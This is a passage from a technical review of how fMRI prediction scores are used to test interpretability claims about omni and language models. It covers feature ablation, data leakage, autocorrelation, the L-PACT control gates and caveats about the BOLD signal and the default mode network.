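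| | Qwen3-Omni | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Ming-flash-omni-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the autoencoder | 8,192 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Features removed | 98 | 115 | 111 |
| Extra drop in prediction score | 0.0101 | 0.0029 | 0.0013 |
| Extra drop in accuracy, all benchmarks | 1.7 points | near zero | near zero |

The drops in the prediction score are small. In an earlier analysis by the team, the original vectors from the same depth scored between 0.34 and 0.38 before any removal. The extra drop is therefore roughly 3% of the score in Qwen3-Omni and less than 1% in the other two models.

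Removing about 1% of the autoencoder's features affected answers most on OmniBench, whose questions combine a sound, a still picture and text. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points, from 61.3% to 51.7%, while removing the controls lowered it by only half a point.

Removing the brain-predicting features hurt accuracy more than removing the controls, but most of the extra loss came from one benchmark. Across all 3,868 questions, Qwen3-Omni got 299 right only with the controls removed and 232 right only with the brain-predicting features removed, a difference of 67. OmniBench accounts for about 52 of these 67, although it has only 571 questions. On the other four benchmarks together, the extra loss was about half a percentage point.

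### What the controls can rule out

The fall in the prediction score was almost guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues chose the features because they correlated with brain activity, and chose controls that correlated with it less. They also kept the readout's weights fixed after the removal. A regression fitted on certain columns will usually predict worse when those columns are set to zero, especially if they were informative. The same applies to MiniCPM-o, whose readout used the vectors from which the team had subtracted the features. The readout also uses the layer where the team removes the features, so the drop does not depend on anything the omni model computes afterwards, and only the questions test whether the model uses the features.

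Controls matter a great deal in the question test because any large enough disturbance will make a model answer worse. The matching failed for the visual network and for the frontal and parietal control network, where the brain-predicting features were between 1.6 and 7 times as active as their controls. The team sensibly left the parcels of both networks out of its main brain result, but the question test still removed all 98 features from Qwen3-Omni, including the ones chosen for these two networks.

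This may be why the damage was mostly on OmniBench. Features that predict the visual network probably carry information about pictures, and three of the other four benchmarks contain only sound. Removing the brain-predicting features could have taken away more picture information than removing the controls did, simply because the controls were less active.

Even the successful matches were imperfect. The team matched activity averaged over each fMRI image, but the removal acts on individual tokens, where the controls were less active. The team also measured activity on *Friends*, and a feature that is rarely active in a sitcom may be constantly active in a music clip. It would be better to measure how much each removal changes the vectors on the benchmark questions, and to choose controls that change them equally. Drawing many control groups this way would also show how much the damage varies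 between groups of the same size. With only one group, an unusually harmless set of controls could make the brain-predicting features look important.

The brain side of the test used only about six minutes of film, from two half-episodes of *Friends* with at most 120 images each. The reported p-values are as low as 10⁻⁵⁵, but they come from comparing 709 parcels as if each were separate evidence. Neighbouring parcels share noise, and all of them responded to the same six minutes. The p-values therefore don't establish whether the difference would appear with another six minutes of film, which is a concern when the drop is only 0.0013.

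The autoencoders are also a weak point. Zhang and colleagues trained each on at most 200,000 tokens of film, whereas Guo and colleagues used 500 million tokens of text. A feature learned from so little data may mix several things, especially when the model processes music or still pictures instead of films.

### Why one model in three matters

The team selected features the same way in all three models, and in each one, removing them lowered brain prediction more than removing controls did. Only Qwen3-Omni also clearly answered worse, which suggests that predicting the cortex is not a reliable sign that a model uses a feature. In the earlier two-by-two table, Qwen3-Omni's features would belong with those that predict the cortex and are used. The other two models' features may belong with those that predict the cortex but are not used, like the baby's cry that a model represents but leaves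 out of its description.

The results show that a researcher who knows only that some features predict cortical activity can't safely assume that removing them will harm the model. Three attempts are too few to estimate how often the model uses brain-predicting features. With one success in three, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 91%.

This holds even when two models seem to have similar features. Zhang and colleagues paired larger sets of brain-predicting features, 184 to 190 per model, between the models. During *Friends*, the activity of the paired features correlated at between 0.51 and 0.53 on average, compared with about 0.04 for pairs of randomly chosen features. So the three models respond to a sitcom in partly similar ways, but only one model's answers clearly depended on the brain-predicting features that the team removed.

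The results for MiniCPM-o and Ming-flash-omni don't rule out that those models use the removed features either. Other features might contain the same information, so the models could answer just as well without the removed ones. The removed features were also a smaller share of the autoencoder, about 0.7% compared with 1.2% in Qwen3-Omni. If removal changed as many answers in these models as in Qwen3-Omni, the pooled test would probably have missed an extra loss of less than about one percentage point.

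The choice of questions could matter even more. The features predict brain responses to the sitcom *Friends*, but most of the benchmark questions are about sounds and music. A model might use a feature for social conflict when processing an episode of *Friends* but not when identifying an instrument. Zhang and colleagues had already produced 2,362 questions about eight-second stretches of *Friends* for another part of their study. Repeating the removal with those questions would better test whether the models use the features on the kind of material for which the features predict brain responses.

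### Training a model to lose its brain prediction

Removing a single feature may not harm a model, because other features can carry the same information. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) used a method that could avoid this problem. They trained language models to produce vectors that predict brain activity badly, then tested what else the vectors had lost.

During this training, a readout learns to predict fMRI recordings from the language model's last layer. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the training signal before it reaches the language model, so the readout learns to predict the recordings better while the language model learns to make those predictions worse. If the readout starts using a second copy of the same information, the training pushes the model to remove that copy too. The model also keeps training to predict words so that it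 doesn't forget language.

As a control, Merlin and Toneva trained other copies of each model the same way but shuffled the fMRI images so that they no longer matched the text. They applied the method to BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The recordings came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio programme. They kept only the comparisons in which brain prediction had fallen significantly and the two copies still predicted words about equally well. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, this left six of the eight participants.

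They then compared the copies on more than 200 datasets that test knowledge of grammar, meaning and other aspects of language. The control copies scored higher significantly more often for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, the difference fell just short of significance with *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055), and with the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the brain prediction, it was inconsistent. Copies trained to predict the brain better outperformed the controls in every setting, although the original models were better than these copies in some settings.

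Merlin and Toneva conclude that predicting the brain is important for linguistic competence. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the team tested competence with probes for linguistic properties, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. The results show that the training removed linguistic information along with brain-predictive information, but not that the model had been using either. The two copies were equally good at predicting words, the one task the models perform by themselves, because the team had required it.

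The shuffled recordings are also an incomplete control. When images and text don't match, the readout can't learn a consistent relationship between them, so training doesn't consistently push the language model to remove anything. With the real recordings, training pushes it to remove whatever varies with the text and affects the brain, which could include something as simple as word length. A stronger control would replace the recordings with an artificial signal that the model predicts equally well, such as one based on word length and frequency. If removing that signal did less harm, the loss of competence would appear more specific to the brain recordings.

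The same approach could help explain the results from the omni models. If MiniCPM-o answered well only because it had other copies of the missing information, training it to predict brain activity poorly should make its answers worse. If it still answered well, the information probably wasn't needed for those questions. The control recordings for a film should be shifted in time instead of shuffled, to keep the slow changes in the BOLD signal.

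### Removing the failing-plan feature

Neither Brain-Scope nor the misalignment experiment tests a named feature. Brain-Scope chose about a hundred features by correlation, without labels, and removed them all at once. To test the failing-plan claim, researchers could remove that one feature and compare the effect on the model's answers about plans that fail with the effect on its answers about details of the same scenes that have nothing to do with plans. They could repeat this with 99 control features, each chosen so that removing it changes the model's vectors by about the same amount. If removing the failing-plan feature harmed the answers about plans more than removing any of the controls did, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 100.

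Removal can also test the claim that the model holds the information for 20 seconds. Suppose the alarm sounds and the question about the burglary comes 20 seconds later. Researchers would remove the feature only from the tokens at the moment of the alarm in one run, and only from the later tokens in another. If only the removal at the alarm makes the answer worse, the model probably retrieves the information from that moment through attention. If the later removal also makes the answer worse, the model relies on the feature staying active.

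The effect on brain prediction would be much harder to detect. In Qwen3-Omni, removing 98 features lowered the score by 0.01 more than removing the controls, or about 0.0001 per feature if each contributed equally. Six minutes of film can't reliably show a difference that small. Researchers would need many hours of recordings, and they would do better to limit the analysis to scenes with failing plans and brain areas chosen in advance. They should also refit the regression without the feature, because a regression can give weight to a feature that tracks only tense music.

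## Ruling out high scores that do not reflect shared features

Removing the failing-plan feature and refitting the regression may hardly change the prediction score, because the regression can rebuild nearly the same prediction from the remaining features. A high score therefore doesn't identify which features a model and a brain share. They may share none, if the score is high only because both signals change slowly or both follow something simple, such as how fast people are talking.

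### Different features, same score

Suppose a video model has two uncorrelated features with equal variance, p for a failing plan and m for tense music, and a voxel responds only to failing plans. The best weights are 1 on p and 0 on m. A second model has neither feature as a separate unit. Its two units are

u = (m + p) / √2 and v = (m − p) / √2

Unit u is most active when a plan fails while tense music plays, and unit v is most active when the music is tense but no plan is failing. Since (u − v) / √2 = p, weights of about 0.71 on u and −0.71 on v give exactly the same prediction as before. The ridge penalty is also the same for both models, because the squared weights add up to 1 in each.

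The second model's units are the first model's features rotated by 45 degrees. The same argument works for any number of features. If Q is a rotation, the features XQ with weights Qᵀb give the prediction XQQᵀb = Xb, and the sum of the squared weights stays the same. Both models therefore get the same score in every voxel, whatever the penalty λ.

Both models have a direction for failing plans, but in the second it is one of infinitely many directions between u and v, and the score gives no reason to single it out. Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, so it would favour the first model in this example (1 against 1.41), but it would favour the second for a voxel that responded to u. Its preference depends on the voxel's tuning as much as on the model's units.

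Rescaling a feature, unlike rotating it, can change a ridge score. If the first model represented failing plans with a tenth of the activity, the readout would need ten times the weight to make the same prediction, and the penalty on that weight would be 100 times larger. The score would probably fall even though the model still held the same information. Scaling every column to the same variance prevents this when each feature has its own column, but not when a feature is a low-variance direction spread over many columns.

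A small part of a network can also score as highly similar to the whole. Bertram and colleagues selected subsets of neurons from recordings of mouse retina and visual cortex. With a good selection method, about 5% of the neurons scored close to the maximum on the standard similarity measures. Those scores would barely change if the other 95% did something quite different.

### When the training data give away the answer

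Test images are too easy to predict when the training data contain their neighbours. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) shows how high the resulting scores can be by reanalysing fMRI recordings of people reading short passages, with one brain response per sentence. Several earlier studies had randomly assigned these sentences to training and test data, so most test sentences had neighbours from the same passage in the training data.

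The team built a set of features with no linguistic content. Each passage had its own columns of numbers, which were zero for every other passage, and neighbouring sentences within a passage had similar values. If sentences 1 and 3 of a passage are in the training data and sentence 2 is in the test data, the regression estimates roughly how active the voxel was during that passage and predicts similar activity for sentence 2. When sentences were split randomly between training and test data, these features predicted the recordings better than the language model GPT2-XL did. They also accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other.

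The published successor to that work, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), tested a wider range of models and methods on the passage recordings and two other datasets from the 2024 paper. With random splits, GPT2-XL was not significantly better than the features without content in any of the three datasets. When whole passages or stories were held out, the score of those features necessarily fell to zero, because the columns for a held-out passage are all zero in training. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed significantly above zero.

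How the team split the data also changed which layers seemed best. In the passage dataset, early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored highest with random splits, while middle layers scored highest when the team held out whole passages. Across the 48 layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the team combined the word vectors. The choice of split alone could therefore reverse a claim that a certain depth of a model matches a certain brain area.

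Holding out whole passages doesn't remove every simple explanation. Hadidi and colleagues found that word position and word rate performed competitively with trained language models on these datasets, and fully accounted for the scores of untrained ones. Feghhi and colleagues had already explained how an untrained network can carry such information. A nonlinear step in GPT2-XL's first layer gives every word's vector a slightly positive average, so when researchers add up the vectors in a sentence, the total grows with the number of words.

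Versions of both problems arise in film studies. The number of subtitle tokens per brain image depends on how much people are talking, even in an untrained omni model. Feghhi and colleagues also cite evidence that the fMRI signal drifts upwards at the beginning of a story. If researchers process every scanning run from its beginning, the time stamps in Qwen3.5-Omni's input could let its vectors predict a similar drift in every run. Holding out whole runs wouldn't prevent this, because the held-out runs would drift in the same way.

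Nastase (2025), reviewing an earlier version of the 2026 paper in *Open reviews*, agreed with the criticism of random splits but warned against dismissing the whole field. A spot check of well-known papers suggested that most had used contiguous splits or separate test stories. Nastase also described the reanalysed datasets as unusual, with small samples and mostly short, simple texts. The link between how well a model predicts brain activity and how well it predicts words failed in these datasets but has appeared in others, including one with fMRI data from about 100 people and another with few people but five hours of stories for each.

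The published paper likewise says many studies avoid these errors. The Algonauts competition avoids the random-split error by testing on separate episodes and films. Smaller leaks are possible in other film studies. If a model receives the preceding 20 seconds of film, its vectors for the first 20 seconds of a test section can include information from training film, unless researchers restart the context at the boundary. Scaling the features with the mean and variance of the whole dataset also leaks a little information from the test data into the training data.

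### How many images count

Even when the split is sound, slow signals make chance correlations larger. Suppose a test film lasts 50 minutes, which gives 2,013 images at one every 1.49 seconds. In both the predicted and the recorded signal, each value correlates at 0.8 with the next one. A standard approximation for the number of independent images is

n_eff = n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

where a and b are the lag-one autocorrelations of the two signals, meaning the correlation of each signal with itself one image later. Here ab is 0.64, so

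n_eff = 2,013 × 0.36 / 1.64 ≈ 442.

The table gives the correlation that a single parcel would need to reach p < 0.05 in a two-sided test.

| Autocorrelation of prediction | Autocorrelation of recording | Effective images | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 2,013 | 0.044 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 442 | 0.093 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 275 | 0.118 |

A correlation of 0.06 would be statistically significant if all 2,013 images were independent (p ≈ 0.007), but it is not with 442 effective images (p ≈ 0.21). The last row could apply to features from long clips because they change more slowly, so comparisons of clip length need the smoothness controls described earlier. Ten hours of test film would still count as more than 5,000 independent images, but the six minutes of *Friends* used to test the removal of features would count as only about 53.

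The formula assumes that the autocorrelation declines exponentially over time, which is only roughly true of the BOLD signal. A safer method is to repeatedly shift one signal in time and recalculate the correlation, as Kauppi and colleagues did with intersubject correlation. In a circular shift, whatever runs off the end moves back to the start, so the shifted signal is as smooth as the original but no longer matches the events on screen. Phase randomisation similarly keeps the strength of each frequency in a signal but scrambles its timing.

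Zhang and colleagues circularly shifted the brain-predicting sparse features they had paired between omni models. The average correlation between paired features was more than 13 times the highest average that any shift produced, so slow signals alone can't explain the match. But both models had processed the same episodes, so the matched features could still follow something as simple as loudness, which a shift test can't rule out.

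### A test that no language model passed

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) requires much more than a significant prediction score. Its framework, L-PACT, has four tests, called gates. To pass the predictive gate, the model's features must predict held-out recordings better than both simple properties of the text and the best of a set of severe controls. To pass the relational gate, the model must reproduce how each part of the brain relates to the others.

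For the mechanism-stripping gate, Jia removed candidate mechanisms, such as surprisal or clause boundaries, from the model's features one at a time. Each removal had to worsen predictions of brain responses linked to that mechanism more than predictions of other responses. The reliability gate compares the model's score, and its advantage over the controls, with how well brain recordings predict each other.

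The severe controls include random features with the same number of columns, random features with the same autocorrelation, circularly shifted features, and text with its words or blocks in the wrong order. Jia then combined everything in one rule:

G = g₁ × g₂ × g₃ × g₄ × c × ρ

The four gates are g₁ to g₄, c is survival of the severe controls, and ρ is replication across recordings. Each is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so one failure makes the product zero.

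The recordings were electrical and magnetic, not fMRI. Brain Treebank and Podcast ECoG used electrodes inside the skull, and MEG-MASC used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. Many comparisons scored favourably before Jia applied the controls, but none passed a gate.

| Gate | Favourable before controls | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 35 of 414 comparisons had a positive correlation | 0 |
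| Relational | 1,224 of 2,304 had a positive similarity | 0 |
| Mechanism-stripping | 2,710 of 4,320 showed a drop after removal | 0 |
| Reliability | 809 reached at least a quarter of the noise ceiling | 0 |

The final table, which combined the gates, had 146 rows. None of them passed, and Jia classified all 146 as explained by the controls.

A test that nothing passes might be too insensitive, so Jia also ran positive controls, which should pass if the method works. An artificial signal planted in simulated data passed all four gates. The recordings contained detectable responses to word onsets and, where the soundtrack was available, to its loudness. In Brain Treebank, one recording's pattern of relations was similar enough to another's to pass the relational gate.

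These controls are useful but less reassuring than they first appear. Only the artificial signal passed all four gates. In Podcast ECoG, one person's brain failed the relational gate as a model of another person's, so a language model's failure there means very little. The gates are also not separate tests in practice. Jia recorded all 4,320 mechanism-stripping comparisons as failures because the predictive gate had already failed.

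The most important result may be that the language model's features correlated positively with the recordings in only 35 of 414 comparisons. Most of the scores tested in the predictive gate were therefore poor to begin with, so the result can't show that controls would explain the much higher scores in film studies.

The rule also makes real effects easy to miss. If a genuine match had an 80% chance of meeting each of the six conditions independently, it would meet all six only 26% of the time. Beating the best control is also harder than beating a typical one. If eight controls were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best would be about 1.4 standard deviations above their average. Some controls also contain real information about language, such as text that has the same words in the wrong order. Jia acknowledges that severe controls can absorb genuine language-related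 signal and that the combined rule can turn partial evidence into a failure.

Coverage was also limited. MEG-MASC supplied 134 of the 146 rows but had only one run suitable for the relational comparison. The language models were small, from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B, and Jia says that larger ones might pass. L-PACT is more useful as a list of controls than as evidence on whether language models resemble brains, and we can learn very little from its results about omni models and films.

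### Comparing patterns instead of single scores

The relational gate comes from a broader effort to replace single scores with patterns that are harder to match by accident. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) tested 47 image and video models on fMRI recordings of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second video clips.

Several very different models tied for the best score in most visual areas. On one common measure, how well a linear regression predicts brain responses, the best models did at least as well as predictions of one person's responses from another's. That measure could therefore no longer show which of the good models were better.

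Höfling and colleagues therefore compared how each model's scores varied across areas. Suppose one person's primary visual cortex predicts another person's primary visual cortex at 0.50, the next visual area at 0.40 and a motion area at 0.10. A model layer that predicts the same three areas at 0.50, 0.48 and 0.49 matches the human score in the first area. But its scores across the three areas correlate with the human scores at only 0.24, because the layer predicts all three areas about equally well.

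These patterns were very consistent between people, and no model reproduced them as well as another person's brain did. The V-JEPA 2 models had the highest scores overall, but the pattern test ruled them out for most areas. This matters for claims that a particular V-JEPA 2 layer corresponds to a particular brain area, such as the earlier prediction about direction of motion.

The test may wrongly fail a layer that contains everything the primary visual cortex represents, because the layer also contains much other information. The main analysis also used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which checks whether the clips that produce similar activity in the model also produce similar activity in the brain. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows that two systems that classify objects in qualitatively different ways can get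 a high RSA score if the images contain certain confounds.

The pattern test suits single features better than whole layers. If the failing-plan feature represents failing plans, it should predict activity well in areas with long temporal receptive windows and poorly in early auditory cortex. A feature for tense music should predict activity in early auditory cortex well.

Scores can also hide differences within one area. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, used recordings of eight people who each saw the same 515 photographs several times. An area's response to a photograph is a pattern across its voxels, and the team looked for the dimensions of these patterns that recurred when a person saw the photograph again. They then measured how much of each dimension a prediction recovered:

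coverage of dimension j = ‖Qᵀu_j‖²

Here u_j is the direction of the recurring dimension, and the columns of Q span the response patterns that the prediction can produce. Coverage is 1 if the prediction can fully produce that dimension and 0 if it can't produce it at all.

Two networks can have nearly the same prediction score while predicting different parts of the response. In 29 cases, a trained network and an untrained copy had scores within 0.01 of each other. In 23 of these cases, their coverage differed by more than it did for 90% of similarly matched pairs of human brains. The trained network usually had greater coverage.

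This method is hard to apply to film data because it needs repeated recordings. The CNeuroMod participants watched only two of the films twice, which allows just one way of splitting the repeats. Nakamura and colleagues also tested only early and intermediate visual areas. The dimensions have no labels, so high coverage would not show that any dimension concerned failing plans.

Neither method examines how a model computes its features. In the digit-recognition experiment by Bertram and colleagues, the ordinary and specialised networks had almost identical RSA scores (0.958 and 0.961). The team then compared how the neurons in each network were organised according to which images activated them. By this measure, ordinary networks had a similarity of 0.958 to each other but only 0.502 to the specialised ones. This comparison requires the responses of individual neurons, which fMRI can't provide.

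### Seven omni models with almost the same map

The seven omni models that Zhang and colleagues compared can hardly be told apart by their brain maps alone. The team mapped each model's prediction score in 1,000 parcels, and the rank correlation between two models' maps averaged 0.987 over the 21 possible pairs.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as one brain-like pattern that all the models share, but differences in noise between parcels could produce the same result. Parcels that respond reliably to films have high noise ceilings, so almost any useful features will score well there. If one model reached 60% of the ceiling in every parcel and another reached 68%, their maps would correlate perfectly even if their features had nothing in common.

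After the team subtracted the shared map, a single pattern accounted for 87.8% of the remaining variation between models. The overall ranking of the models was also stable across participants, with an average rank correlation of 0.958. The scores therefore contain some consistent information about the models, but most of it concerns how strongly each one predicts the same areas. The scores did not clearly follow ability, as their correlation with the models' results on three benchmarks was 0.29 (p = 0.54).

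Dividing each parcel's score by its noise ceiling would show how much of the similarity between the maps comes from the reliability of the fMRI data. Researchers could also make a map from an untrained omni model, or from simple measures of the picture and sound. If that map also correlated at about 0.98 with the others, the pattern would be almost no evidence of what the trained models had learned.

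### Evidence that scores reflect more than artefacts

Some evidence from language models suggests that prediction scores depend on what a model has learned. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that correlations between language models and fMRI recordings persist when researchers reduce the number of dimensions or use other similarity measures. The correlations were also specific to models trained on human language, which would be surprising if any large set of smooth features could produce them.

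In their sentence recordings, Lepori and colleagues found that the sparse features that predict brain responses also tend to be general ones. These features did better than a control in which the researchers paired brain responses with the wrong model features. If a flexible readout were only exploiting quirks of the model, one might expect it to rely on obscure features at least as often as general ones. The finding therefore supports some real overlap between the main things a language model represents and the main things language areas respond to.

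A high score doesn't settle whether the model and the brain share features, because a voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Lepori and colleagues accept that general features may predict voxels well only because fMRI is a coarse measure. They reply that a coarse set of features unrelated to the brain could still have failed. That is true, but it rules out only the least interesting alternative, that any coarse set of features would predict voxels well.

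*Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* identified the words that mattered most for predicting brain activity in two fMRI datasets. Most of these words carried meaning and linked parts of the text, and they largely differed from the words that mattered for predicting the next word. Merlin and Toneva found that when language models were trained to predict brain activity poorly, their performance dropped most on tests of meaning and syntax. Both results are hard to explain if scores depend only on position or speech rate. But they support a broad overlap in meaning, a much weaker claim than a match between one brain area and one named feature.

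### The minimum controls for a film study

A film study that uses a prediction score to check an interpretability claim needs at least these controls.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Hold out whole films, restart the model's context at the boundary, and choose layers, penalties and scaling using only training film | Information leaked from training to test |
| Shift the prediction in time many times, by at least 30 seconds each time | Two slow signals matched by chance |
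| Add columns for brightness, motion, cuts, loudness, speech rate and time since the run began, with their own penalty | The model predicts the brain through simple properties of the film |
| Repeat the analysis with an untrained copy of the model, using the same layers and number of columns | The architecture or the number of tokens produces the score |
| Plant an artificial signal of the expected size in the recordings | The method is too insensitive to find a real effect |

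No single control can replace the others. If the recordings drift upwards at the start of each run and the model's vectors contain the time, the prediction can match the drift. Shifting the prediction breaks that match, which makes the drift look like a significant result. The column for time since the run began removes this effect. Comparison with an untrained model won't reveal that a feature has learned to detect tense music rather than failing plans, so a test of the failing-plan label also needs a column for the music.

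Researchers should report how much the trained model adds to the simple columns and the untrained model combined. They should measure this separately for each participant, in brain areas chosen in advance and on at least two films. They should also choose the main comparison in advance, because a rule that requires beating the best of eight noisy controls will reject some real effects. If the trained model adds nothing, that result counts against the claim only if the analysis detected a planted signal as large as a real failing-plan response would be.

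## What is not understood about the brain data

Planting a signal in the data can show that an analysis could have detected a response to failing plans, provided the real response resembles the planted one. Researchers have to guess which areas respond, how late they respond, whether their signal rises or falls, and whether every viewer responds alike. If one of these guesses is wrong, the feature may not predict the brain data even though the claim about it is true. The guesses are least certain for areas with long temporal receptive windows, which matter most for this claim.

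### Late responses and long windows

The BOLD signal rises and falls at different speeds in different brain areas. *Beyond the canonical HRF* measured the shape of the response during three short animated films by fitting a separate weight at each delay up to 20 seconds, instead of assuming a standard curve. In visual cortex, the response to brightness looked much like the standard curve. Responses to picture contrast and soundtrack pitch peaked earliest in sensory areas and later elsewhere, with some of the latest peaks in the default mode network. The paper interprets the late peaks as a sign of long temporal receptive windows.

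The response curves behind some of these late peaks are unreliable. The researchers split the viewers into two halves and correlated their average response curves. The correlation was above 0.9 for contrast in visual cortex. For pitch in *Despicable Me*, it was only 0.2 to 0.3 in the default mode network and lateral prefrontal areas, where the researchers acknowledge that their method may have overfitted. They also tested the features largely one at a time. In *The Present*, pitch predicted activity mainly in visual cortex, probably because the sound changed along with the picture.

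Even a reliable late peak wouldn't establish a long window, because an area whose blood vessels react slowly can respond late to something that was on screen for an instant. In studies that vary clip length, the average over a clip of W seconds is centred W/2 seconds before the clip's end, so lengthening the clip from 3 to 24 seconds moves the centre from 1.5 to 12 seconds before the end. An area with a slow BOLD response might therefore be predicted better from longer clips even if its neurons respond only to the present. Scrambling experiments are less vulnerable to this problem, because the same vessels supply the area in the intact and scrambled versions.

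People's ratings also lag behind the film. A separate group of viewers moved a joystick to rate how well they could perceive the characters' thoughts and feelings. In *The Present*, the BOLD response appeared to peak only 1.6 to 2.4 seconds after these ratings, presumably because the raters needed a few seconds to form a judgement and move the joystick. If researchers ask people to mark when a plan fails and then assume the usual BOLD delay, they will look for the response too late.

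### When the signal falls but the tissue works harder

A falling BOLD signal may not mean neurons are less active. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) measured blood flow and oxygen use as well as the BOLD signal while 40 people did calculations. Thirty of them also recalled events from their lives. Normally, blood flow increases by about twice the percentage that oxygen use does. If flow increases too little, the blood loses oxygen and the signal falls. In the standard model they tested, a 23% rise in oxygen use with a 5% rise in flow lowers the signal by about 1.3%.

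During a calculation task, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction to the BOLD signal in 31% of the voxels where the signal rose and 66% of those where it fell. Measurement noise could explain some of this. Where the signal fell, the typical change in oxygen use was close to zero, and if the true change were zero, noise would give it the wrong sign half the time. But when Epp and colleagues applied stricter criteria, such as requiring a significant change in blood flow or oxygen use, the mismatch remained in 68% to 78% of the voxels with a falling signal, compared with 11% to 29% of those with a rising one. A rise in the signal is therefore fairly good evidence that metabolism increased, but a fall is poor evidence that it decreased.

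Measurements of glucose use support the same conclusion. *Task-evoked deactivations* found that glucose use increased in the posterior cingulate cortex, part of the default mode network, while the BOLD signal there stayed the same or fell. *Mapping dynamics in neuronal activation and molecular connectivity with functional PET*, a review, describes the same mismatch during working memory tasks and with music, but not during Tetris. One proposed explanation is that inhibitory neurons use energy while lowering the BOLD signal.

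A mismatch between the BOLD signal and oxygen use that stays the same throughout a film barely lowers the prediction score, because the regression can give the feature a negative weight. The sign of that weight is then hard to interpret. A mismatch that changes during the film is a bigger problem. Epp and colleagues found that in 48% of the voxels where the BOLD signal fell during calculation and rose during recall, the signal followed oxygen use in one task but not the other. If the same thing happens when a viewer switches from working out a burglar's scheme to remembering a phone call, no single weight will fit both moments. The experiments didn't use films, so it is unclear how common the problem is during film watching.

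### What the default mode network does during a story

The default mode network contains many of the areas with long windows, but researchers disagree about its role in following a story. In *Fragmentation and multithreading of experience in the default-mode network*, Yazin, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) propose that the network's prefrontal parts hold separate predictive models of situations, people and actions. They asked 58 people to watch a short film and press a button whenever their beliefs about one of the three changed. They then looked at fMRI recordings of 111 other people watching the same film. The lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex responded most to updates about situations, the front part to updates about people, and the upper part to updates about actions. The main results also held for 52 people listening to a story.

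Thye, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectivity of semantic and default mode networks during narrative comprehension*, put more emphasis on maintenance and suggest that people need prolonged access to the default mode network to hold and revise a model of the narrative. Konishi, McLaren and colleagues (2015), in *Shaped by the Past*, give the network the broader role of letting stored information guide thought in place of the immediate surroundings. In their experiment, activity in medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate areas rose when people judged where a shape had been on the previous trial and fell when they judged where one was on the current trial.

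The accounts overlap, but they suggest different responses to the burglary example.

| What the network does | Between the phone call and the empty safe | When the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Updates separate predictive models | Little response unless beliefs change | A brief rise, mainly in the area for actions |
| Maintains a model of the narrative | Sustained activity | Activity continues as viewers revise the story |
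| Lets stored information guide thought | A rise when viewers think back to the call | A fall if the alarm draws them to the present |

A feature that stays active for 20 seconds fits the second row best. If the first account is right, that feature could predict the network's response poorly even though the model and the viewer both track plans. Researchers should therefore include separate columns for the feature's level and for changes in it. If only the changes predict the response, the poor prediction comes from the assumption that a feature held for 20 seconds implies 20 seconds of cortical activity.

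A response in the default mode network doesn't show which mental process produced it. Wen, Mitchell and Duncan (2020), in *The Functional Convergence and Heterogeneity of Social, Episodic, and Self-Referential Thought*, compared six conditions, including moral dilemmas, spatial navigation and rest. They found broadly similar activity maps, and each of the network's three subsystems responded to some extent in every condition. A video model's "failing plan" feature that predicts activity in this network might therefore be tracking memory or thoughts about oneself.

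The network's areas also differ in how closely they follow a film. *Inter-subject Functional Correlation Reveal a Hierarchical Organization of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Systems* found consistent responses across people in the precuneus, but classed the angular gyrus and ventromedial prefrontal cortex as driven mostly by internal activity. In those two areas, even perfect features of the film might predict only a small part of the activity. A low score there is weak evidence about the video model unless it is also low relative to the noise ceiling.

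### Attention, arousal and familiarity

Viewers do not follow every scene equally closely. Wallace, Mckeown and colleagues (*Mapping patterns of thought onto brain activity during movie-watching*, 2025) interrupted 120 people at different points in three 11-minute film clips and asked what they were thinking. They related the answers to brain recordings of 44 other people who had watched the same clips uninterrupted. Sensory cortex was more active at moments when people reported being engaged with the sights and sounds, and people remembered those moments better. Intrusive, distracting thoughts were more common when activity in frontal and parietal control areas was lower.

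People also reported more distraction during the documentary *Citizenfour* than during *Little Miss Sunshine* or *500 Days of Summer*. A model may therefore predict brain activity better for one film than for another only because people paid more attention to the first. Within a film, a feature for failing plans could predict activity in frontal and parietal areas simply because viewers stop daydreaming when an alarm sounds.

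Arousal is another likely confound. A burglary going wrong is exciting, so a feature that tracks excitement could be mistaken for one that tracks failing plans. Pupil size gives a rough measure of arousal. *Beyond the canonical HRF* used pupil recordings from 1,884 young people who had watched videos outside the scanner. Changes in pupil size correlated with activity in the insula, the thalamus and the temporoparietal junction, which Lerner and colleagues found to have a long window. Pupils also shrink about 0.7 seconds after the picture brightens, so a regression that includes pupil size needs a column for brightness too.

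Eye movements also create a mismatch, because a video model usually receives the whole frame while a viewer sees fine detail only near the point of gaze. When the alarm sounds, most viewers may look at the burglar's face, which changes activity in visual areas even if they haven't grasped that the plan has failed. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording where each viewer looks and adding features from that part of the frame to the encoding model.

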